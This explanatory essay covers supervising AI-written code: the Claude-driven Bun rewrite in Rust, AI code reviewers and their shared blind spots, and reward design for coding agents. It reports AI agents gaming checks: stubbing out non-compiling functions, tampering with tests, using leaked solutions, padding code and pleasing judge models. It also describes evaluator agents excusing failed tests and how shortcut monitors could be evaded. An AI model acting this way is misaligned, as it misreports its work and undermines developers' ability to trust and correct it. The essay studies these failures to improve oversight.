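Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, divided review between reading and testing when he supervised a rewrite far too large to read in full. Bun is a popular set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of its code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, between 3 and 14 May 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his own employer's product.

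The final change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take one person about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year.

Bun had many memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it. Sumner considered stricter coding rules, but human reviewers would have had to enforce them, and their attention was scarce. He chose to rewrite Bun in Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors automatically.

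Sumner and Claude discussed the plan for about three hours, and Claude then wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust and a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. During the translation, Sumner read the agents' output for signs of trouble and usually corrected their instructions instead of the code. For example, when functions would not compile and some agents replaced them with empty versions, Sumner added a rule to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

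Other copies of Claude reviewed every line. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions, and read a large part of the code alongside the original. For the rest, he relied on Bun's existing test suite, which on Linux had 60,624 tests making almost 1.4 million checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Before merging, Sumner confirmed that they all passed on every platform and that none had been silently skipped.

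By July, people had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that worked before the rewrite and failed after it. Many came from lines that look almost the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. The Zig version ran the instruction every time, but Rust leaves this kind of assertion out of the version users receive. The developers' own builds therefore worked, but users lost part of the feature that updates a web page as they edit its code. Someone comparing the two lines side by side could easily have missed the difference.

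A careful reader might have caught another regression. An agent had set a size to 64 where the original used 2,048, and a comment next to it marked the value as temporary. The change lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The test suite had not exposed the new limit, but large projects reached it.

Sumner also separated merging from release. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzz tests, which led to about 15 more pull requests that people reviewed. According to Sumner, Claude Code had used the new version since 17 June. Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports this. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. These are good results, but the 19 regressions are only the ones people noticed in about two months, and nobody has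 estimated how many remain.

The project also suited this approach unusually well. The old program served as a detailed specification for nearly every line, and the tests had accumulated over years. Because the agents kept the original structure, the developers already understood the design of code they had not written. An agent that builds a new feature has no older version to compare against and often writes its own tests. A reviewer then has to judge the design as well as the code that implements it, and can rely much less on automated checks.

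## Review by other AI models

Jarred Sumner could not read all million lines of the new Bun, so copies of Claude reviewed what other copies had written. AI review is already routine in open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents had written 72% of 39,122 review comments on agents' pull requests in popular projects. Teams that rely on such reviews assume that a model can find the flaws in a similar model's work.

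### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that checking code can take much less work than writing it. An agent may have to search widely for a correct change, but a single well-chosen test can show that a change is wrong. In their experiment, OpenAI's code reviewer found a large share of the known serious issues with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code.

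Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is usually easy. A reviewer who is told about the flaw in the hypothetical invoice endpoint can confirm it with one request. Finding it without a hint is harder, because the reviewer has to think of that request. Showing that the endpoint has no flaws is harder still.

OpenAI's experiment used issues that an earlier reviewer model had raised and people had confirmed, so it could not measure how often the reviewer overlooks flaws that nobody has noticed.

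Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit of checking on puzzles, mathematics and factual questions, using 37 models:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers that a checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were consistently higher on certain mathematical and logical tasks, probably because a checker can redo a calculation, whereas a misremembered fact looks much like a correct one. For code, a checker can also look for an input that makes the program fail. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes a system that compares how several candidate programs behave and designs inputs likely to expose errors. It identified correct programs more accurately than existing methods,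 by up to 10–15%.

*The Verification Horizon* argues instead that coding agents can now easily produce sophisticated solutions, and that checking them reliably has become the harder problem. People often can't state everything they want until a bad result shows them what they left out. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, so the argument about unstated requirements matters more in practice.

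OpenAI and the Qwen Team disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI's evidence concerns flaws that someone can demonstrate, while the Qwen Team asks whether the work does everything its user wanted. A reviewer who doesn't know that invoices are private is no better able to notice a missing ownership check than the author who left it out. No test input can show that tax rates belong in a shared table. For missing policies and poor structure, there is little reason to expect checking the work to be easier than producing it.

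### Critics trained on planted bugs

OpenAI researchers first developed model critics to help people grade AI answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave graders critiques written by a model, and the graders found more flaws in about the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious.

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors planted bugs so that the researchers would know what a good critique should mention. A contractor inserted a subtle bug into code from ChatGPT, described it as if they had found it in review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers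 trained another model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that this model predicted would rank highly.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. It also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest total:

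predicted ranking score + *k* × number of passages criticised

Raising *k* favours longer critiques, which find more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and could not explore a project. The planted bugs also differed from the mistakes that models make naturally.

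### The cost of false alarms

Two numbers describe the trade-off that McAleese and colleagues faced:

precision = correct comments / all comments

recall = flaws found / flaws present

Suppose 100 pull requests contain 40 flaws, and a team can set its AI reviewer to cautious or thorough. Each correct comment identifies a different flaw.

| Setting | Comments | Correct comments | Precision | Recall |
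|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 | 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Thorough | 120 | 30 | 25% | 75% |

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a flaw saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. Each comment from the cautious setting then saves an average of 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 37 minutes, and all 25 save about 15 hours. Each comment from the thorough setting saves only 1.25 minutes on average, so all 120 save two and a half hours. The thorough setting finds ten more flaws, but the team spends more time on the extra comments than it saves by catching those flaws.

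The thorough setting is better if the flaws are serious enough. Its 95 extra comments take 1,375 minutes to handle, so it saves time overall if each flaw would waste more than about 138 minutes. A team might therefore use it for changes to invoice permissions and use the cautious setting for help pages.

The calculation assumes that developers read every comment. OpenAI chose high precision for its reviewer and accepted somewhat lower recall, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Giving the reviewer better tools can improve both. When OpenAI let GPT-5 explore the whole project and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

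### How many known bugs review agents find

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark called CRBugBench from bugs that people had found and fixed. It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private Microsoft code bases. Human reviewers caught half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, and people found the rest later. AI agents reviewed each change with the bug still in it and were not told there was one. Three judge models then decided by majority vote whether any of the agent's five top-ranked comments described the bug.

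On the open-source tasks, the best agent's recall rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, over five months of model releases in 2026. Reviews with Opus 5 cost about $3 each and found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that had got past review. Combining the human reviews with the agent's would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

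The agents did worse on bugs that required knowledge of the project. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. These visible bugs were half as common in the private code as in the open-source code, which partly explains why recall fell by up to 25.5% there. Human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, while agents were relatively better at catching severe bugs.

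Most failures occurred in diagnosis, since the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated its intended behavior. Running the code might have exposed the error, but agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps.

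CRBugBench measures recall but not precision. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the study did not check whether the comments about other issues were correct.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report much lower recall than the CRBugBench study, with the best systems finding about a third of known defects. The difference probably comes mainly from the models tested, since GPT-5-mini scored almost the same in both studies, finding 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people had found after the code was merged.

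The study by Pereira and colleagues also shows why a team should not judge a reviewer only by whether its comments seem helpful. Judge models rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

### What developers do with the comments

OpenAI reports that authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from its AI reviewer. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. This is only a rough measure of precision, because an author may make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct comment about a minor problem.

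*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But anyone working on the pull request can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, so these rates can't show which tool is most accurate.

Cynthia and colleagues read developers' replies in 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114, the developer had accepted the agent's suggestion anyway. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, often because of project needs that the agent could not see. In 67, the agent was wrong. Replies were rare, so these proportions may not hold for all unresolved comments. Still, an unwritten rule can evidently cause a false alarm as well as a missed flaw. For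 example, a reviewer might report a security hole if it didn't know that a shop deliberately let accountants read colleagues' invoices.

### Why models miss the same flaws

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of flaws will get past both. But if the second reviewer misses 80% of the flaws that the first one missed, 32% will get through. Correlated errors like these also make the two-reviewer estimate of undiscovered flaws too low.

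A reviewer from the same family as the model that wrote the code has had similar training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that without an outside specification, the reviewer also has only the code to work from.

Measuring shared mistakes requires a correction for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their errors are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). A standard measure of similarity removes this chance agreement:

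similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and account for the models' confidence. Across 130 models, they found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers.

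Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Later studies found similar patterns:

- Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models agreed more often than chance would predict even when both were wrong, especially if they had the same developer.
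- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

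For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the vote could not pick it out when most models were wrong. An overseer faces the same difficulty with the six models that secured different tasks in the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions, where many models can choose the same plausible wrong answer. Code reviewers more often fail by missing a problem, so tests on code are better evidence about review.

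### Same-model and cross-model review

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

Much of this gain may have come from using a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The scoring may also have disadvantaged Claude, because a program matched reviews to errors partly by comparing their words with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

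The two models also tended to find and miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors in its first review. If the models had found errors independently, about 24 would have appeared in both lists (56 × 64 / 150), but 35 did. Using another company's model reduced the overlap but did not make the reviews independent.

Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. They had GPT-5.6 Sol combine three separate reviews into one, using either its own reviews or reviews from three different models. They also tried simply asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive review:

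| Review method | Recall, bugs caught before merging | Recall, bugs found after merging | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
| One review, asked to be comprehensive | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

The more comprehensive prompt worked best and cost least, though it did little for Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) also found little benefit from a second model. Combining a second model's comments with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 added more false alarms but hardly any new bugs. None of the five models tested found anything in 19 of the 150 code samples.

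The evidence for cross-model checking is stronger outside code review. Lu, Teehan and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. Strong models were especially likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. The study used open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier.

For code review, a model's ability and knowledge of the project seem to matter more than who made it. If two reviewers are equally good, it is sensible to choose the one from a different family than the model that wrote the code, as a precaution. But no model will know about a policy that the maintainer hasn't shared.

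### Debate before a judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models defend opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Each debater tries to expose errors in the other's argument, whereas a critic usually reports once and gets no rebuttal. The hope is that the judge can then decide a hard question by checking a few disputed points, and that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one.

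Suppose one model argues that the invoice endpoint is ready to merge, and its opponent replies that customers can open each other's invoices. The first model might answer that the login requirement prevents this. The opponent could then give the exact request that gets past it. The judge would only need to try that request, without reading the rest of the code.

McAleese and colleagues describe debate experiments that used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories the judges had not read. Debate showed potential to help judges answer more accurately, and their accuracy tended to be higher when the debaters were more persuasive. The researchers knew the correct answer to each question, so they could measure the judges' accuracy. The experiments therefore support debate as a way to help someone who lacks information, but they don't show that it works for questions to which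 nobody has a checkable answer.

A dispute about how the web shop should organise its tax rates would be one such dispute. The judge might learn from the debate that the choice depends on what the shop plans to sell, but would still have to know those plans and decide how much extra complexity was worthwhile. A persuasive debater could win without the better design.

McAleese and colleagues suggest that a single critique may be substantially weaker than a debate, but none of the code-review experiments described here tested debate. Shared blind spots would be a problem for debate too. If neither model checks whether one customer can open another's invoice, the judge won't hear about the security hole.

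## Rewards for qualities that tests cannot measure

Human and AI reviewers find flaws after an agent has produced them. Training could make such flaws rarer, but only if flawed work earns a lower reward than sound work. A coding agent's reward usually comes from tests, so a flaw that the tests miss does not lower the reward. Developers have therefore begun to base rewards on rubric scores, vulnerability detectors and users' replies as well.

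### Why a pass/fail reward preserves false passes

Reinforcement learning usually has two aims: to raise the average reward, and to keep the new model close to the old one so that it doesn't lose other abilities. The standard measure of the distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single task, let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the old model produces the answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability that the new model does, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training looks for the *p* that maximises:

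Σ *p*(*y*)·*r*(*y*) − *β*·Σ *p*(*y*)·ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. The number *β* sets how strongly training holds the model back. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so *r*(*y*) − *β*·ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for *p* gives:

*p*(*y*) = *q*(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*) / *Z*

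Here *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with the same reward doesn't change.

Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts at a task are sound, 20% are false passes and 60% fail the tests. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and *β* is 0.56, so exp(1/*β*) is about 6. After training, 40% of attempts are sound, 40% are false passes and 20% fail. The pass rate has doubled, but half of the passing work is still flawed.

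*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that GRPO, a popular training method, fits this framework. GRPO samples several attempts at a task and compares each one's reward with the group's average. With a pass/fail reward, repeated rounds raise the model's chance of success above that of the original model. But success here means passing the check, and the mathematics does not distinguish sound work from flawed work that passes.

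The formula treats each answer separately, but when a real model learns from one answer, its behaviour on similar answers changes too. If one shortcut produces false passes on many tasks, the model may learn it faster than it learns many different sound solutions, and the share of passing work that is flawed can then grow.

### Adding a judge

Now suppose that a judge model reads every attempt that passes the tests. It accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the false passes. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 18 sound ones and 6 false passes, so 75% of the accepted work is sound. If only accepted work earns the reward, the same amount of training gives a better mixture:

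| | Before training | Reward from tests | Reward from tests and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| False passes | 20% | 40% | 23% |
| Fails the tests | 60% | 20% | 27% |
| Sound share of work that passes the tests | 50% | 50% | 69% |

More training would bring the last figure closer to 75%. If the judge always gave the same verdict on the same work, the figure could not exceed 75%, because flawed work that the judge passed would get the same reward as sound work.

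Random errors do less harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, explains that these errors shrink the learning signal to the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Sound work still earns more on average than a false pass, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

Judge models seem to make mostly repeatable errors. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 check 100 rubric items five times each, and 98 of them got the same verdict every time. The researchers consider this a strength because it makes scores reproducible. But in training, it also means a mistaken verdict can reward the same flaw repeatedly.

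### When the model learns to please the judge

The judge in the example accepted 30% of false passes before training and accepts 72% afterwards, although the judge itself has not changed. Training increased the ratio of false passes the judge accepts to those it rejects sixfold, so most of the remaining false passes are of the kind the judge misses. A judge's accuracy on the old model's work therefore overstates its accuracy on the new model's.

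The model may also find new ways to win the judge's approval, such as adding confident comments to poor code. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that doesn't serve the goal behind it. If the model learned to get the judge to accept 90% of its false passes, the judge would accept them as often as sound work and would no longer improve the mixture.

A developer could not detect this from the judge's scores, which would keep rising. The developer has to ask people to grade fresh samples of the trained model's work without seeing the judge's verdicts, then correct the judge where its verdicts differ from theirs.

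### Weighted sums and gates

Rewarding quality fails quickly if nothing checks that the code works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes a training system called REAL. When its developers rewarded code quality alone, the model produced empty code or comments, which scored well because they contained nothing to criticise.

The obvious remedy is to add the two scores together, for example:

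reward = 0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × quality score

Suppose an agent makes three attempts to repair the invoice endpoint. The first is very well organised but breaks three of the ten tests. The table compares this weighted sum with a gate, which gives the same sum if every test passes and zero otherwise. The last column shows a compromise.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Quality score | Weighted sum | Gate | Compromise |
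|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished but broken | 7 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Plain but working | 10 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Untidy and broken | 2 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.04 |

Under the weighted sum, the polished patch that fails its tests earns the highest reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that fixed weighted sums are common. It advises against any sum in which a proxy can make up for failed tests, and recommends gates or filters instead. Cognition's FrontierCode uses gates called blockers, which set a score to zero when a change fails an essential requirement.

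A gate gives the two broken attempts the same reward, so if every attempt at a hard task fails, the model learns nothing from it. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the compromise in *SWE-TRACE*, a system for training coding agents. Let *s* be a rubric score from 0 to 1, and *γ* a number between ½ and 1:

reward = (1 − *γ*)·*s* if any test fails; *γ* + (1 − *γ*)·*s* if all tests pass

The table uses *γ* = 0.6. This is still a weighted sum, but it ranks every passing attempt above every failing one because the tests are scored all or nothing and carry more than half the weight.

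That ranking helps only when at least one attempt passes. Han and colleagues use GRPO, which subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the group contains only the two broken attempts, their rewards of 0.40 and 0.04 become +1 and −1, the same as if one had passed and the other had failed. On tasks too hard for the model, it therefore trains on the rubric alone, and if the rubric rewards polish, the model will learn to polish broken code.

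Rewarding a model for the share of tests its program passes is another way to learn from failures, but it may not help much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with a pass/fail reward in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* and found no reliable improvement in the final results. Programs that passed more tests were often no closer to a full solution, and partly correct programs could push the model in conflicting directions.

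A quality score also has to differ between attempts. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward with the same weights as the example, 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security. In its pilot evaluation, the static analyser that supplied the security score found no problems in any model's code, so every program got full marks for security. The score could not distinguish safe code from code with flaws that the analyser missed.

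### Three demands on a verifier

The Qwen Team describes how it has dealt with these problems in training Alibaba's models. *The Verification Horizon* sets three demands on a verifier, meaning anything that scores an agent's work:

- **Scalable:** it is cheap enough to score the enormous number of attempts that training needs.
- **Faithful:** its scores reflect what the user wants, not a narrow substitute.
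- **Robust:** it stays accurate on unusual work, and while a model is training against it.

The paper argues that most existing verifiers meet only two of these demands. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. Judge models are scalable and can assess more of what the user wants, but a stronger model can exploit their weaknesses. Human experts are faithful and robust but can't grade every attempt. The team therefore combines several verifiers and keeps revising them as its models improve.

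### Bad tasks and shortcuts

The team starts by removing tasks with misleading tests. A judge agent explores each project and checks whether the request is clear and whether the tests match it. Some requests referred to private chats that an agent could not read, and some tests required a spelling mistake in the output. On tasks that people had labelled, the best version of the judge reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 91% for clarity and 81% for the match between request and tests. Judging the match is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests cover.

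Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A task can therefore look difficult when it is really unfair. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two versions of SWE-bench and made little difference on a third.

Even with sound tasks, an agent can pass the tests without solving the problem. In one set of training attempts, the model Qwen-Turbo passed 60.0% overall but 72.3% of those in which it retrieved material containing the solution. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where tasks did not need it. The model still tried to tamper with the tests in some attempts, but those passed less often than average.

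The team then added a monitor that examines the agent's commands, network access and edits. If it finds a known shortcut, it lowers the reward for that behaviour. After each period of training, another agent reads a sample of attempts and looks for new shortcuts to add to the list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
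| Passes without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes (sum of the two) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Without the monitor, the rate of passes free of flagged shortcuts fell sharply late in training, while the overall pass rate could stay high. Someone who looked only at the tests would conclude that the monitor had made the model worse. In the run without the monitor, the model came to rely more on shortcuts instead of keeping its original mixture of sound work and false passes, as the formula predicts for separate answers.

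The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% is less conclusive than it looks, because the same monitor penalised the model in training and decided which passes counted as clean. A model that switched to a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would get the same result. The clean rate also does not measure ordinary false passes, such as honest work with a security hole. A stronger test would have people inspect a random sample of the "clean" passes, or use a second monitor that was not used in training.

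### Judging web pages

Tests are particularly weak for web pages, which also have to look right and respond well to the user. The Qwen Team gave a judge model the code, screenshots and a checklist averaging 26 items per task, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. On 671 tasks, this method ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human evaluators did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match).

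On single comparisons between two models' pages, however, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would do better if every comparison had a winner, so ties were probably involved in many of the disagreements. The judge model that ranked the eight models most accurately agreed with people least often on single comparisons.

Both results can be true because errors cancel over many tasks. Suppose a judge picks the better of two pages only 55% of the time, and its errors are independent. Over 671 tasks, it would still favour the better model more than 99% of the time. A developer can rely on that average to rank models, but reinforcement learning uses the scores of individual attempts. For a reward, agreement on single comparisons therefore matters more than the ranking, and the level of that agreement casts doubt on the paper's description of judge models as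 faithful.

Judges that were given only code and screenshots also encouraged padding. As training went on, the model wrote longer styling and script code, which raised its scores. The team responded with an interactive judge. A planning model reads the page's structure and lists actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and a judge model scores the recording and the code against the checklist. Extra code that does nothing on the page adds little to the recording. Under this reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher than with the other two judges.

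The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts at each task, then trained a model on the chosen attempts. The model's score in the team's own human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence of quality than most of these studies offer, because people did the final grading. But the planner chooses all its actions in advance, so the judge can miss a fault that appears only after an unexpected response. The team acknowledges that automated judges struggle to assess qualities that people notice at a glance, such as smooth animation.

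### Learning from users' replies

A user who asked for the work is a better source on its purpose than any judge model. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 sessions between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. A judge model labelled each reply as positive, neutral or negative towards the assistant's previous work, and quoted the words that supported the label. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. People complain about mistakes but rarely praise good work, and usually just ask for the next thing.

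Leaving out the passages that drew negative replies made the model worse. Its average score on three versions of SWE-bench was 37.2%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on all the sessions. A rejected answer may still contain many sensible steps. A method called Span-KTO gave better results. It makes the model more likely, compared with a frozen copy of itself, to produce passages that users approved and less likely to produce those they rejected. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 54.2% with ordinary training to 59.8% with Span-KTO, and the score on the company's own benchmark rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

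Most of this evidence comes from task benchmarks, although a judge model also rated the new model as communicating better and wasting less effort when it failed. Users' replies are unlikely to help with flaws that take time to appear. A user won't complain about a customer-facing page that shows the right total, even if other customers can open the same invoice. The user's next request would count as neutral, and the method trains the model to imitate neutral passages, so the model would learn to repeat the flaw.

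### Judging whole projects

The Qwen Team used an evaluator agent to grade complete projects that another agent built from written descriptions. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Some fixed the other agent's mistakes before grading the project, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best project on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but an even longer list of rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

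The team then used the evaluator to select training examples. A model trained on 9,139 selected examples scored 23.5%, compared with 21.6% for the same number of random ones. But training on all 19,050 available examples, without the evaluator, gave 24.8%, so the selection was useful mainly for training on less data. The team measured the evaluator's accuracy by its agreement with the projects' original tests, so these results can't show that it detects flaws the tests miss.

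### Rubrics measured by test results

Several other teams designed rubrics for coding agents in 2026 and evaluated the rubrics mainly by whether they helped agents pass more tests. In Raghavendra and colleagues' system, an agent explores the code base before writing the rubric, so the criteria can name the relevant files and functions. A judge model then scores each proposed change without running it. The researchers used the scores to choose among 16 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, not to train a model. The chosen Qwen3-Coder attempts passed the tests 54.2% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the best alternative method and 39.6% for a random choice.

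They also examined cases where a change passed the tests but got a low rubric score. GPT-5 classified 54% of the rubric's objections as useful, often because the change missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% were not useful, for example because the rubric required one particular solution. An agent trained on these scores would learn to satisfy the bad objections along with the good ones. Human solutions that the projects had merged earned only 82% of the available points on average, which also suggests that the rubrics included requirements that maintainers did not need.

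In SWE-TRACE, the rubric covers which files an agent should change, what kind of edit it should make, and whether it avoids needless steps. The score applies to the whole finished attempt. With the compromise reward, the larger of two models passed 63.5% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.1% when the reward came from tests alone, and used about 10% fewer tokens. Han and colleagues argue that a pass/fail reward can't favour a well-designed patch over a poor one that also passes, but they did not measure whether their own agent's patches were better designed.

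*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) applies a rubric while the agent is still working. The agent proposes several next steps, or several short sequences of steps, and a judge model picks the best. The rubric's four criteria are following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The researchers keep an attempt for training only if its final code passes the tests. They report higher test accuracy and fewer bad working habits. None of the criteria covers whether the finished code is secure or easy to change.

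In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a rubric to reward unfinished attempts, which saves the computation needed to complete them. A model trained this way solved 51.6% of tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts, and training used about half as many tokens. The rubric and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60–65% of the time. But the researchers kept a rubric only if it improved the prediction of test results, so it probably shares the tests' blind spots, and the disagreements should not be read as quality that the tests missed.

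### A reward for secure code

The best tests of whether a new reward improves its target quality come from work on security. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a vulnerability detector and used it as a reward. They started from databases of real vulnerable code and had a language model write programming requests likely to lead an agent to repeat each type of flaw. During training, they gave the detector the type of flaw to look for.

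Running tests for 24,000 invented requests would have been expensive, so the researchers used resemblance to the original model's code as a rough sign that the new code still works. The reward is:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Correctly formatted code gets 1 for format. Security is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 if it finds one. Length is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original model's version, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 outside those limits. Similarity, from 0 to 1, compares the structure of the two programs. Three invented cases show how the parts work together:

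| Program | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No vulnerability found, normal length, similarity 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Vulnerability found, normal length | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
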